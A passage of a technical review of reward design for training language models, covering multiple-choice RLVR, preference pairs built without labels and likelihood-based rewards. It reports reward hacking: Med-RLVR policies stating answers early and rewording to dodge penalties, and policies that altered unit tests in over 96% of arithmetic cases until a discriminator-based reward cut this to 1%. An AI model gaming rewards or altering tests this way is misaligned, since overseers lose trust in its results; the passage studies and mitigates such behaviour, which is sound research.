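| Original multiple-choice questions | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
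| Curated distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The headline gains of about 3.2 points are over the untrained models. The gains over models trained on the original questions are smaller, at 1.7 and 2.5 points. The paper also reports three repeat runs, but they do not show whether these smaller gains are stable, because the scores labelled as training on the original questions are almost identical to those of the untrained models. In law, curation added 2.7 points for a 14-billion-parameter model, on a test of only about 100 questions.

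One worked example also raises a doubt about the measurement. The model had always answered a question about heart murmurs correctly, but the three "new" distractors that supposedly fool it are word for word the same as the original three. This may be a misprint, or strength estimated from a few samples may be noisy.

### Keep the options, remove them or drop the question?

Developers disagree about whether to use multiple-choice questions. *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them unchanged to train AlphaMed, two medical models built on instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. The training set had about 19,000 questions, mostly from medical licensing and entrance exams, and the reward was 1 if the final letter was correct and 0 otherwise. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 58.7% to 76.2% on MedQA and from 13.0% to 22.1% on MedXpertQA, a much harder test.

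AlphaMed also outscored UltraMedical, a medical model of the same size trained with preference data generated by using stronger models. It scored 76.2% against 75.7% on MedQA and led by almost 5 points on MedXpertQA. The two models differ in training data as well as method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the answer key. Meta had used preference training on the Llama models that AlphaMed started from, so AlphaMed meets only the looser standard for doing without preference data.

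The quality of the questions mattered. Doubling a small sample of MedQA questions from 1,200 to 2,400 raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 59.9%, but there was no gain from doubling a sample of yes/no questions that a program had generated from research abstracts. The policy learned the yes/no questions within about 20 steps, and after that few of them produced both right and wrong answers.

A model trained only on questions that it had answered correctly five times out of five before training outperformed HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA, even though HuatuoGPT's developers used GPT-4o's written reasoning and a reward model. This is surprising because a model has little to learn from a correctness reward on questions it already gets right. Part of the gain probably came from drawing out the model's existing abilities, and Liu and colleagues doubt that the benchmarks measure real progress in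 reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues had more mixed results with *Med-RLVR*. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with no instruction tuning, so their experiment comes much closer to the strict standard. The reward was 1 for a right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format, which put the reasoning in a marked thinking section before the answer. The trained model roughly matched a supervised fine-tuned model on new MedQA questions and beat it by about 8 points on health questions from MMLU-Pro. However, the fine-tuned model had learned to answer without reasoning, so the gap partly reflects the benefit of reasoning before answering.

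Midway through training, the policy began to open its thinking section with the answer, such as "The correct answer is C", and only then explain. Later it moved its reasoning to before the thinking section. By the end it mostly reasoned inside the thinking section, but it still stated the answer early on some questions. The team tried to penalize early answers, but the policy switched to other wordings. Taking points off for wrong answers made early answers more common and slightly lowered accuracy.

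The policy lost no reward by skipping the reasoning, which suggests that for a model of this size the written steps contributed little to choosing the letter. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, add two penalties to the reward. One compares the thinking section with a list of phrases that give the answer away, and the other applies when too much text comes before that section. They report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy. But both penalties check the form of the response, so fluent but faulty reasoning can still avoid them.

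Other teams see the format itself as the problem. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a training set that excludes multiple-choice and true/false questions because a model can get them right through incorrect reasoning. The team also prompted a model to guess the answers to the remaining questions without reasoning, and removed any question it got right within eight tries. Random guessing would get 90% of four-option questions right in eight tries, so this filter would have removed most of them anyway. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) converted multiple-choice questions to fill-in-the-blank or short-answer form to prevent guessing.

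Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested the conversion in *Nemotron-CrossThink*. They removed the options from questions that made sense without them and discarded questions that didn't, such as "Which of the following ways we can file taxes?" They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same broad mixture of subjects with and without options. The model averaged 56.9% over seven benchmarks when every question was open and 55.7% when some had options. The open version did better even on several multiple-choice benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the advantage that Guo and colleagues found in matching formats.

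Removing the options makes marking harder because a correct answer may be worded differently from the key. Akter and colleagues used exact matching and kept only questions with answers of ten words or fewer, but they acknowledge that this still marks some correct answers wrong. ByteDance used a language model to decide whether two answers were equivalent. On 456 deliberately difficult cases, its basic checker was right 82.7% of the time, and a version that reasoned before deciding was right 99.3% of the time. Removing the options therefore reduces false acceptances, but it either increases false rejections or requires a verifier that uses more compute. This can be worthwhile because false acceptances usually do more harm than false rejections.

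Whether to remove the answer options also depends on the subject. A mathematics problem can usually be answered without them, and developers have plenty of open-ended problems to use instead. A question asking for the "best next step" in treating a patient may have several reasonable answers unless the options limit the choice. For questions like that, improving the distractors looks more promising than removing the options.

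### Does the training carry over to free-form answers?

Most users do not supply a list of options, so a policy that learns only to choose among them is of limited use. There is little evidence on whether training on multiple-choice questions helps a model answer without options. Liu and colleagues tested AlphaMed only on questions with fixed answers, and *Med-RLVR* used only multiple-choice tests. Guo and colleagues included one benchmark in short-answer form, PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Training on the original multiple-choice questions raised Qwen's PubMedQA score from 69.5% to 72.5%, while Llama's fell from 78.0% to 77.8%.

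Akter and colleagues' runs on single datasets are more revealing. After training only on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 48.3% to 22.0% on MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, and from 40% to 5% on another set of competition problems. Training instead on multiple-choice questions written by language models raised its MATH-500 score to 54.2% but lowered its competition score to 35%. The format alone therefore cannot explain the collapse, but developers should not assume that skill at choosing options will carry over to open-ended problems.

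There is better evidence that training on open questions improves performance on multiple-choice ones. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other expressions, and the models also improved by 12 to 25 points on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. When the team compared training formats, leaving out multiple-choice questions worked best.

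They also showed how much current models rely on the options. On mathematics and engineering questions with such answers, OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% with the options and 62.9% without them, and Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop is inevitable, since producing an expression is harder than recognizing it. But in one example, the Qwen model worked backwards from the options when it had them, and made false assumptions and reached a wrong answer when it didn't.

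Open questions do not guarantee sound reasoning either. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined frontier models' solutions to science problems and found that 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came from invalid shortcuts. These included numerical search, guessing a formula and checking a remembered answer against the stated conditions, all of which work without a list of options. The study tested finished models and did not measure the effect of training, but a reward based only on the final answer would give full credit to correct answers reached this way.

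### Questions on which reasonable people disagree

Using an answer key assumes that one option is right. For a question of value, such as whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence to protect someone else, the key can record only what a majority chose or what some authority decided. Suppose 60% of a panel favours disclosure and 40% opposes it. If the key lists disclosure, the minority's answer earns zero reward, and a policy that maximizes the reward will always recommend disclosure. Preference labels from the same panel could preserve the split, which corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.4 in the Bradley–Terry model.

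Strong distractors make the problem worse. An option that attracts many wrong answers exposes a misconception when the question is factual, but when the question is contested, it may be the other defensible view. People curating distractors would look for such options, and a check for answers with the same meaning would not catch them. Medicine has some of this difficulty too, since clinicians do not always agree on which response is better, as Liu and colleagues note.

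In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to moral dilemmas, using rubrics rather than an answer key for the reward. Experts had written the rubrics for MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning. Each rubric lists weighted criteria, some for things a good response should do and others for faults. The reward is the weighted share of good criteria the response meets minus the weighted share of faults it commits, so it runs from −1 to 1. Two responses that reach different conclusions can both score well.

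A person or model still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 mark a varied set of responses, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to reproduce its judgments. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the everyday dilemmas, but on only 69% of the questions that asked for reasoning within a particular moral theory. This is much closer to a reward model trained on AI feedback than to an answer key, although GPT-5 marked the responses against criteria rather than ranking them.

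On the everyday dilemmas, training with the best algorithm raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.37 to 0.67 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.44 to 0.69. On both models, DAPO, a relative of GRPO that simply maximizes the reward, outperformed FlowRL, which is designed to preserve a variety of high-scoring responses. The researchers had expected FlowRL to do better on moral questions. When they mapped high-scoring responses by meaning, those to moral dilemmas clustered more tightly than solutions to mathematics problems.

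They conclude that alignment does not necessarily need algorithms that preserve diversity. That may hold for this reward, but the result is little evidence of how much people disagree. A rubric that gives points for considering everyone affected and weighing the trade-offs could make responses more alike on those points even if their recommendations were opposite.

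## Can preference pairs be built from data that nobody labelled for preference?

DPO and reward-model training work the same way regardless of how the responses came to be labelled chosen and rejected. Researchers have therefore built pairs by matching a right answer with a wrong one, a demonstration with the model's own attempt, a popular post with an unpopular one, and an original text with a damaged copy. The two responses in such a pair usually differ in other ways too, and the model learns those differences along with the intended one.

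### Right answers against wrong ones

In *ProDS*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs from MMLU questions, whose answer key gives only a letter. They use the full text of the correct option as the chosen response and that of a randomly picked wrong option as the rejected one. For example, one question asks how many homomorphisms (maps that preserve addition) there are from the integers into Z₂, the group with two elements. The options are 1, 2, infinitely many and 0, and the correct answer is 2. If the random pick is "infinitely many", that becomes the rejected response and "2" is the chosen one.

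Training on this pair makes "2" more probable relative to "infinitely many", but it also favours digits over words and short responses over long ones. These side effects cancel out across many questions only if right and wrong options look alike on average. If exam writers make the right option longer by qualifying it more carefully, the model also learns to prefer longer answers. A random distractor may also be too implausible for the model to learn much from it. And because both responses are bare options, the pair contains no information about how to reason or explain.

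ProDS used these pairs to select training data, not to train its final model. It worked out how DPO on the pairs would change a model's parameters, then picked the 5% of about 270,000 ordinary training examples that would change them most similarly. Llama 2 7B scored 50.8% on MMLU after fine-tuning on that selection, compared with 50.2% for an earlier selection method and 51.6% for the full dataset. This is weak evidence that the pairs are useful, and the paper suggests that multiple-choice answers may contain little information about preference.

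Preference pairs can be built from full solutions by checking which answers are correct. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that reasons before choosing between two responses. To make its training pairs, two small models answered each question several times, and a rule-based verifier marked the answers. A question gave a pair if it had at least one right and one wrong answer, so questions that the models always or never solved gave none.

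About 180,000 of the 420,000 pairs came from this procedure, and the rest had preference labels. Only one in eight of the 32-billion-parameter judge's training pairs was a verified pair. The 7-billion-parameter judge trained on none, yet it picked the correct solution from two answers to a MATH problem 88.0% of the time. The experiment shows that such pairs are easy to make, but it does not measure how much they improve a judge.

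Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured how strongly an accidental difference between paired responses can affect a policy. They used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B, which normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response, on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The trained model wrote 81.1 headings per response, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, it wrote 6.1. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses alone lowered the original 5.9 to 4.4. If right solutions are slightly shorter or tidier than wrong ones, DPO could exaggerate that difference in the same way, so developers have good reason to match chosen and rejected responses for length and format.

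### Demonstrations against the model's own output

Fine-tuning datasets already contain good responses. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, builds preference pairs by using these as the chosen responses and the policy's own answers to the same prompts as the rejected ones. A DPO-style loss trains the next version of the policy on these pairs, and that version writes the rejected answers for another round. SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. OpenAI's ChatGPT had written the chosen responses in that experiment, so the policy was learning to write like another model.

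A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows where this process ends. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from π_l. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

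In SPIN, the current policy is both π_ref and π_l. With β = 1, the two cancel and leave π_w, so the optimal policy matches the demonstrations exactly. With a smaller β, one round of training can overshoot, but the only fixed point is still a policy that matches the demonstrations, because π_w/π_l is then 1 for every response and training changes nothing. SPIN always treats the policy's own responses as rejected, even when they are better than the demonstrations, so like supervised fine-tuning, it is limited to the quality of the demonstrations.

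Pan and colleagues prove that when the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones, the DPO update for small β is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. They compared the two methods on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model, DPO scored 37.6% and fine-tuning 35.8%. On four other benchmarks, their scores differed by less than a point.

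Pairs of this kind can also teach a reward model to recognize the author. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one to score human captions above a model's captions for the same images. It agreed with a benchmark's preference labels only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When choosing among several captions, it favoured those that mentioned things that weren't in the picture. The reward model had learned how human and model captions differ in length and style, rather than how they differ in accuracy.

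Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine demonstrations with a verifier, so that the policy can become more accurate than imitation alone would make it. They train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs. Its output D is the estimated probability that a response is a demonstration, and the policy's reward is

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes the verifier}] \times D(\phi(y), x)$$

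Here φ(y) is the part or summary of the response that the discriminator receives as input. A response that fails the verifier gets no reward, however natural it looks. The discriminator continues to train alongside the policy. If it were perfect, D would equal ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ and π are the frequencies of the response's features in the demonstrations and in the policy's outputs.

In a story-writing experiment, more than half the stories from ordinary RLVR had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human-written stories. If tone were the only feature and the policy's share were exactly half, an ominous story would get a reward of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. As the policy's share fell towards 10%, both rewards would move towards 0.5. The reward therefore discourages any habit the policy overuses, even if nobody listed it in advance.

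| Task | Verifier | Demonstrations | Result before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Unit tests | Human fixes | 50% to 65% fixed |
| Writing stories | A language model compares the story with a human one | High-scoring Reddit stories | 2% to 22% of comparisons won |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Tests that the policy can alter | Solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which cheat | 20% to 60% solved |

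In bug fixing, RLVR alone was about as accurate as the combined reward but tended to rewrite the whole program, while the combined reward kept the small edits typical of human fixes. The discriminator alone also kept edits small but did not improve accuracy. On the arithmetic task, policies trained with RLVR after fine-tuning on the demonstrations altered the tests in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty. The combined reward cut this to 1%. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell, probably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to detect.

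Only the bug-fixing experiment clearly uses no preference labels in the training it adds. In the story experiment, the "verifier" is a model judging which of two stories is better, and Reddit votes selected the demonstrations. Choosing the features also takes some care. When the discriminator read whole stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung back and forth.

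### Votes and reverted edits

Public websites contain millions of judgements that nobody collected for training language models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained preference models, their name for reward models, on pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. For Stack Exchange and Reddit, they treated the higher-scoring post as the chosen response. For Wikipedia, they looked for apparent vandalism that editors had reverted and ranked the restored text above the vandalized version.

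After preliminary training on the web data, the models needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy, though they still needed some for fine-tuning. They adapted better when they had first learned to label individual texts as good or bad than when they had first learned to rank pairs.

Votes on Stack Exchange are effectively preference labels. People vote for answers they find useful, and the site uses the votes to put better answers first. Training on these votes saves the cost of hiring annotators but still relies on preference judgements.

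Pairs built from votes are also less careful comparisons than an annotator would make, because a voter need not have read both answers. Suppose 1,000 people see an early answer and 5% vote for it, while 200 people see a later answer and 15% vote for it. The early answer wins by 50 votes to 30, even though people who saw the later one were three times as likely to vote for it. Voters can also favour humour over accuracy, so a joke on Reddit can outscore a correct explanation.

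A reverted edit is closer to implicit feedback, since the editor was repairing an article, not rating text. It is also a direct comparison, because the editor saw two versions of the same passage and kept one. But when the reverted edit is vandalism, it is usually so much worse than the original that a model learns little from the pair about the difference between a good response and a slightly better one.

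### Originals against damaged copies

Damaging a good text produces a worse one, so the two can form a preference pair without anyone judging them. Li and colleagues did this with image captions from a public collection of 70,000. A typical edit changes one fact, such as the colour of a fence behind two horses. Other edits attach the end of a different caption, shuffle and drop sentences, or substitute the caption of another image. A simple program produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

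Li and colleagues' reward model is a small addition to Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model. Qwen3-VL takes the image, prompt and caption as input. The reward model averages Qwen3-VL's activations for the caption's tokens at one intermediate layer into a vector h, then computes the score w · h. Training adjusts only w, which has 2,048 numbers in the smallest version, leaving Qwen3-VL unchanged. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to make original captions score higher than damaged ones. The table compares how often the largest version and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agree with the benchmark's labels.

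| Benchmark | Trained on damaged captions (32B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| MMRB2, average of four tasks | 59.9% | 59.7% |

Li and colleagues still used labelled data to choose the layer. They picked it by accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, which raised accuracy by 5.8 points over using the last layer in the 4-billion-parameter version. The other two benchmarks are therefore the fairer tests, and the lead is clear on only one of them. On MMRB2, Qwen3-VL scored 64.6% when the team simply asked it to judge the responses, higher than the reward model built on it.

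They also compared damaged captions with RLAIF-V, a dataset of AI-labelled preference pairs. With 15,000 pairs of each kind and Qwen3-VL's parameters fixed, the model trained on damaged captions scored 3 to 4 points higher on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. But when the team trained the whole 2-billion-parameter model on the RLAIF-V pairs, its accuracy on those categories rose to 61.3%, above the 57% to 58% reached with damaged captions. The advantage may hold only when developers want a reward model that takes very little compute to train.

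Even careful edits did not remove the effect of length. About two thirds of the pairs had equal lengths, and the damaged captions were only about 5% shorter on average. Yet on safety and bias questions, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. In repeated runs, the smaller version tended to give higher scores to shorter responses and the larger one to longer responses, so the training pairs did not determine which length a model would favor.

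Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, use a related method that works on plain text and needs no editing. They split each passage of mathematical web text in two. The passage's own second half is the chosen response to the first half, and the second halves of the other passages in the batch are the rejected responses. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 pairs.

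After 11 million tokens of this training, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a text benchmark with preference labels, rose by up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points on mathematics. Accuracy on safety questions also rose by 5.4 points in the same setting, although the training text was about mathematics. These figures are the peaks reached during training, as measured on the benchmark itself, so the result was again selected using preference labels. The final scores were 36.2% for a reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model and 57.0% for one built on a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model. Guessing gives about 25%.

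Fan and colleagues also used their reward models to pick the best of several solutions and to train policies with GRPO. They report large gains in mathematics, matching or exceeding those from strong supervised reward models of similar size. These gains are more encouraging than the benchmark scores, but mathematics was also the subject of the training text. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another form of pretraining, in which a reward model learns to tell policies apart.

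In both text and images, the rejected response has to be hard to distinguish from the chosen one. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only between sentences, the overall gain shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8. They think this filled the batches with unrelated passages, whereas cutting anywhere kept neighbouring pieces of the same document together. Li and colleagues' model reached 99% accuracy in training when every rejected caption came from a different image, but it did worse than an untrained model on the benchmark. It could tell a caption about horses from one about a kitchen by topic, without checking any facts.

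### Which side of the pair matters more

For DPO, Pan and colleagues find that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They used an existing reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter fine-tuned model on different pairs from each ranking. When the rejected response was the worst of the five, replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. Keeping the best response as the chosen one but rejecting the second-best instead of the worst lowered the score only to 33.6%.

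Raising the quality of the chosen response also widens its gap with the rejected one, so the team ran another test to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7 to 9 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only about 1 point.

Geng and colleagues started from the same model and got a result that seems to conflict with this. For each prompt, they took the chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the policy's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with Tülu 3's preference data, which relied on much stronger models. Fine-tuning on responses from the same 3-billion-parameter model did not help. Model size was a good substitute for a judge, since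 GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs.

The formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain how weak responses can improve a stronger policy. Suppose a good habit appears in 60% of chosen responses and 50% of rejected ones. Training to the optimum multiplies the policy's odds of showing the habit by (0.6/0.5)/(0.4/0.5) = 1.5 when β is 1, but by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, when β is 0.1. With β at 0.1, a policy that showed the habit half the time would end up showing it 98% of the time, far more often than the chosen responses do. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows that DPO can go beyond its examples. It amplifies bad habits in the same way, as happened with the bold headings.

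Geng and colleagues also found that chosen responses from a model much weaker than the policy gave smaller gains, and that once their quality reached the policy's level, further improvement added little. Taking chosen responses from a 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse, perhaps because DPO was training it away from responses that were better than its own. The two studies suggest that the chosen response should be at least about as good as what the policy already writes, and that it should differ from the rejected one in a way worth amplifying. Their results differ on how much better chosen responses help beyond that level, possibly because Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests of knowledge and reasoning.

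For pairs built from right and wrong answers, this favours complete solutions with sound working over the text of a multiple-choice option. For demonstrations, it favours finding good ones over generating new rejected responses. For votes, it favours threads with an excellent top answer, even if the runner-up has nearly as many votes. When the rejected response is a damaged copy, the original is the preferred response, so its errors go uncorrected, and DPO can reduce only the kinds of error that the damage imitates.

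Reward models are different, because they have to recognize bad responses as well as good ones. Li and colleagues trained two versions on different subsets of the damaged captions, split by how easily another image-text model could detect the damage. The two were within a point of each other on Multimodal RewardBench but 6.4 points apart at detecting hallucinations. Neither kind of damage matched the policy's real mistakes closely enough to be useful in practice. When reward models trained on damaged captions chose from 16 of the policy's captions, the chosen caption contained about as many hallucinations as the one the policy would normally have given.

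The team then replaced the damaged captions with the policy's own incorrect outputs, which an automatic check had identified. The share of selected captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell by 5.1 points, even though the new reward model did worse on VL-RewardBench. The same check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

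## Can the probability of a reference answer serve as the reward?

SPIN turns the good answers in a fine-tuning dataset into preference pairs, but developers can also use them to score the policy's reasoning directly. The policy reads a question and writes its reasoning. The training program then inserts the dataset's reference answer in place of the policy's own answer and runs the model over the text again to compute the probability of each token in the reference answer. The reward is higher when the reasoning makes the reference answer more probable.

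A likelihood reward of this kind needs no verifier or preference labels, so it is attractive for questions whose answers a simple rule can't check. But it needs a reference answer, so it relies on the judgement of whoever wrote that answer. For this reason, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates it from rewards that a model derives from its own certainty or from agreement among its samples.

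### From token probabilities to a reward

Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and a\* a reference answer of n tokens. The model gives token t of the answer the probability

$$p_t = \pi(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_1, \dots, a^*_{t-1})$$

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies these probabilities, a method it calls VeriFree. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages them. Other researchers use the logarithm of the product, sometimes divided by the length of the answer. The table gives example calculations for a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and a 200-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.8.

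| Reward | Formula | Three tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.072 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Mean token probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | −2.63 | −44.6 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t$ | −0.88 | −0.22 |

Sequence probability does not work as a reward for the long answer. If better reasoning raises every token's probability from 0.8 to 0.85, the log-probability rises by about 12, but the sequence probability rises only from 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and an update proportional to that difference has almost no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore the scale, but then nearly all the credit in a group would go to the highest-scoring response.

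The formulas also differ in how they treat a single unlikely token, which may just be an unexpected word choice. If the probability of the short answer's third token fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the sequence probability would fall tenfold and the log-probability would fall by 2.3, but the mean token probability would fall only from 0.60 to 0.57.

All the responses to a question share one reference answer, so dividing the log-probability by that answer's length shrinks their rewards by the same factor. GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. In algorithms without that step, dividing by length only reduces the weight of questions with long answers.

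### The link to exact-match rewards

Sequence probability is closely related to the binary reward of ordinary RLVR. Suppose a verifier accepts only the exact reference answer. The expected reward for a piece of reasoning is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}[a = a^*]\big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*] = \pi(a^* \mid x,z)$$

which is the sequence probability. In the three-token example, the verifier would give a reward of 1 about 7% of the time. Eight answers sampled after the same reasoning would all get zero 55% of the time, whereas VeriFree gives the reasoning 0.072 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two rewards produce the same update on average and that VeriFree's update is never the noisier one. The equivalence fails when the verifier accepts more than one wording, such as 1.6 for 8/5.

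A VeriFree update adjusts the probability of the reasoning according to its advantage and trains the model to write the reference answer after that reasoning, weighted by the answer's sequence probability. Log-probability rewards also train the model on the reference answer, but the weight is always 1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this fixed weight encourages bad reasoning. If the reasoning arrives at 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, a fixed weight still trains the model to write 6 after that reasoning, while VeriFree gives the mismatch almost no weight.

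They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separate model checked the answers. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods scored about the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%. Because these were base models, the experiment nearly meets the strict standard for training without preference data.

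Other teams have had less success with VeriFree. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, also trained the 8-billion-parameter base model on general questions. It averaged 48.4% over six benchmarks with VeriFree and 51.7% with a rule-based verifier. Their smaller model took slightly longer to train with VeriFree than with a model as the verifier. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree's published code on Qwen2.5-7B and got an average of 49.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained with a learned verifier. Both teams were testing VeriFree against their own methods, which is a reason for some caution, but VeriFree has not reliably matched verifiers outside its developers' experiments.

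### Averaging the token probabilities

RLPR takes the mean token probability of the reference answer, subtracts the score that answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. This is meant to reward only what the reasoning adds. But a group baseline cancels any amount subtracted equally from every response, so any benefit must come from the floor at zero or from how the subtraction interacts with RLPR's filter, which drops questions whose rewards vary little. Yu and colleagues report that leaving out this correction lowered scores by 2.7 points on one benchmark and 2.4 on another.

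Gupta and Joshi also checked whether the reward ranks right answers above wrong ones, the first condition for a useful signal. People marked eight responses to each of 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions. On the general questions, the chance that a right response outscored a wrong one was about 0.90 for mean token probability, 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based verifier. The rule-based verifier often rejected correct answers worded in unfamiliar ways. On the mathematics questions it already scored 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

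For training, Yu and colleagues used 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, three of them mathematical.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.9% | 35.6% | 19.9% |
| Rule-based verifier | 52.6% | 38.5% | 25.3% |
| RLPR | 53.6% | 42.3% | 26.0% |

The lead over the rule-based verifier is clear only for Llama. The choice of formula had a much larger effect. When the team replaced the mean with the sequence probability, Qwen's accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% it had before training. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, the team had not restricted the data to very short answers, and a long answer is more likely to contain at least one improbable token.

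### Rewards that depend on the whole group

Two methods score a response together with the others in its group. JEPO, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, developed for long answers such as proofs, gives a group of G responses the joint reward

$$R(z_1,\dots,z_G) = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi(a^* \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

JEPO averages the probabilities of the reference answer before taking the logarithm. Suppose one piece of reasoning gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. Averaging their log-probabilities gives −3.5, the logarithm of about 0.03. JEPO gives −0.8, the logarithm of 0.45, which is the policy's chance of writing the answer if it used one of the two at random. As the group of responses grows, the reward approaches the logarithm of the policy's overall chance of writing the reference answer. To decide how much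 credit one response deserves, JEPO subtracts the same quantity computed from the other responses.

*NOVER* (2025) starts from perplexity, the exponential of the negative length-averaged log-probability. Lower is better, and the three-token answer has a perplexity of 2.4. For reasoning of m tokens, NOVER uses the modified version

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_t \log p_t}{n\,(1+\log m)}\right)$$

It then ranks the responses and discards the perplexities. For questions with one right answer, only the best response gets a reward. For open-ended tasks, the reward falls in equal steps, so eight responses get 1, 7/8, 6/8, down to 1/8. Ranking keeps rewards on the same scale whether the answer has three tokens or 200. The factor 1 + log m favours longer reasoning when the answer is equally probable, and a second reward counteracts this by counting how many other responses are both longer and worse.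 A slowly updated copy of the policy supplies the probabilities.

### The formulas compared on short answers

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested all of these formulas except NOVER's in one set-up. They trained the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, so the comparison meets only the looser standard for doing without preference data. Two datasets had short answers that a program can check: MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. The baselines were reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward and supervised fine-tuning on the answers without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on new problems when the trained model always picks its most probable next token.

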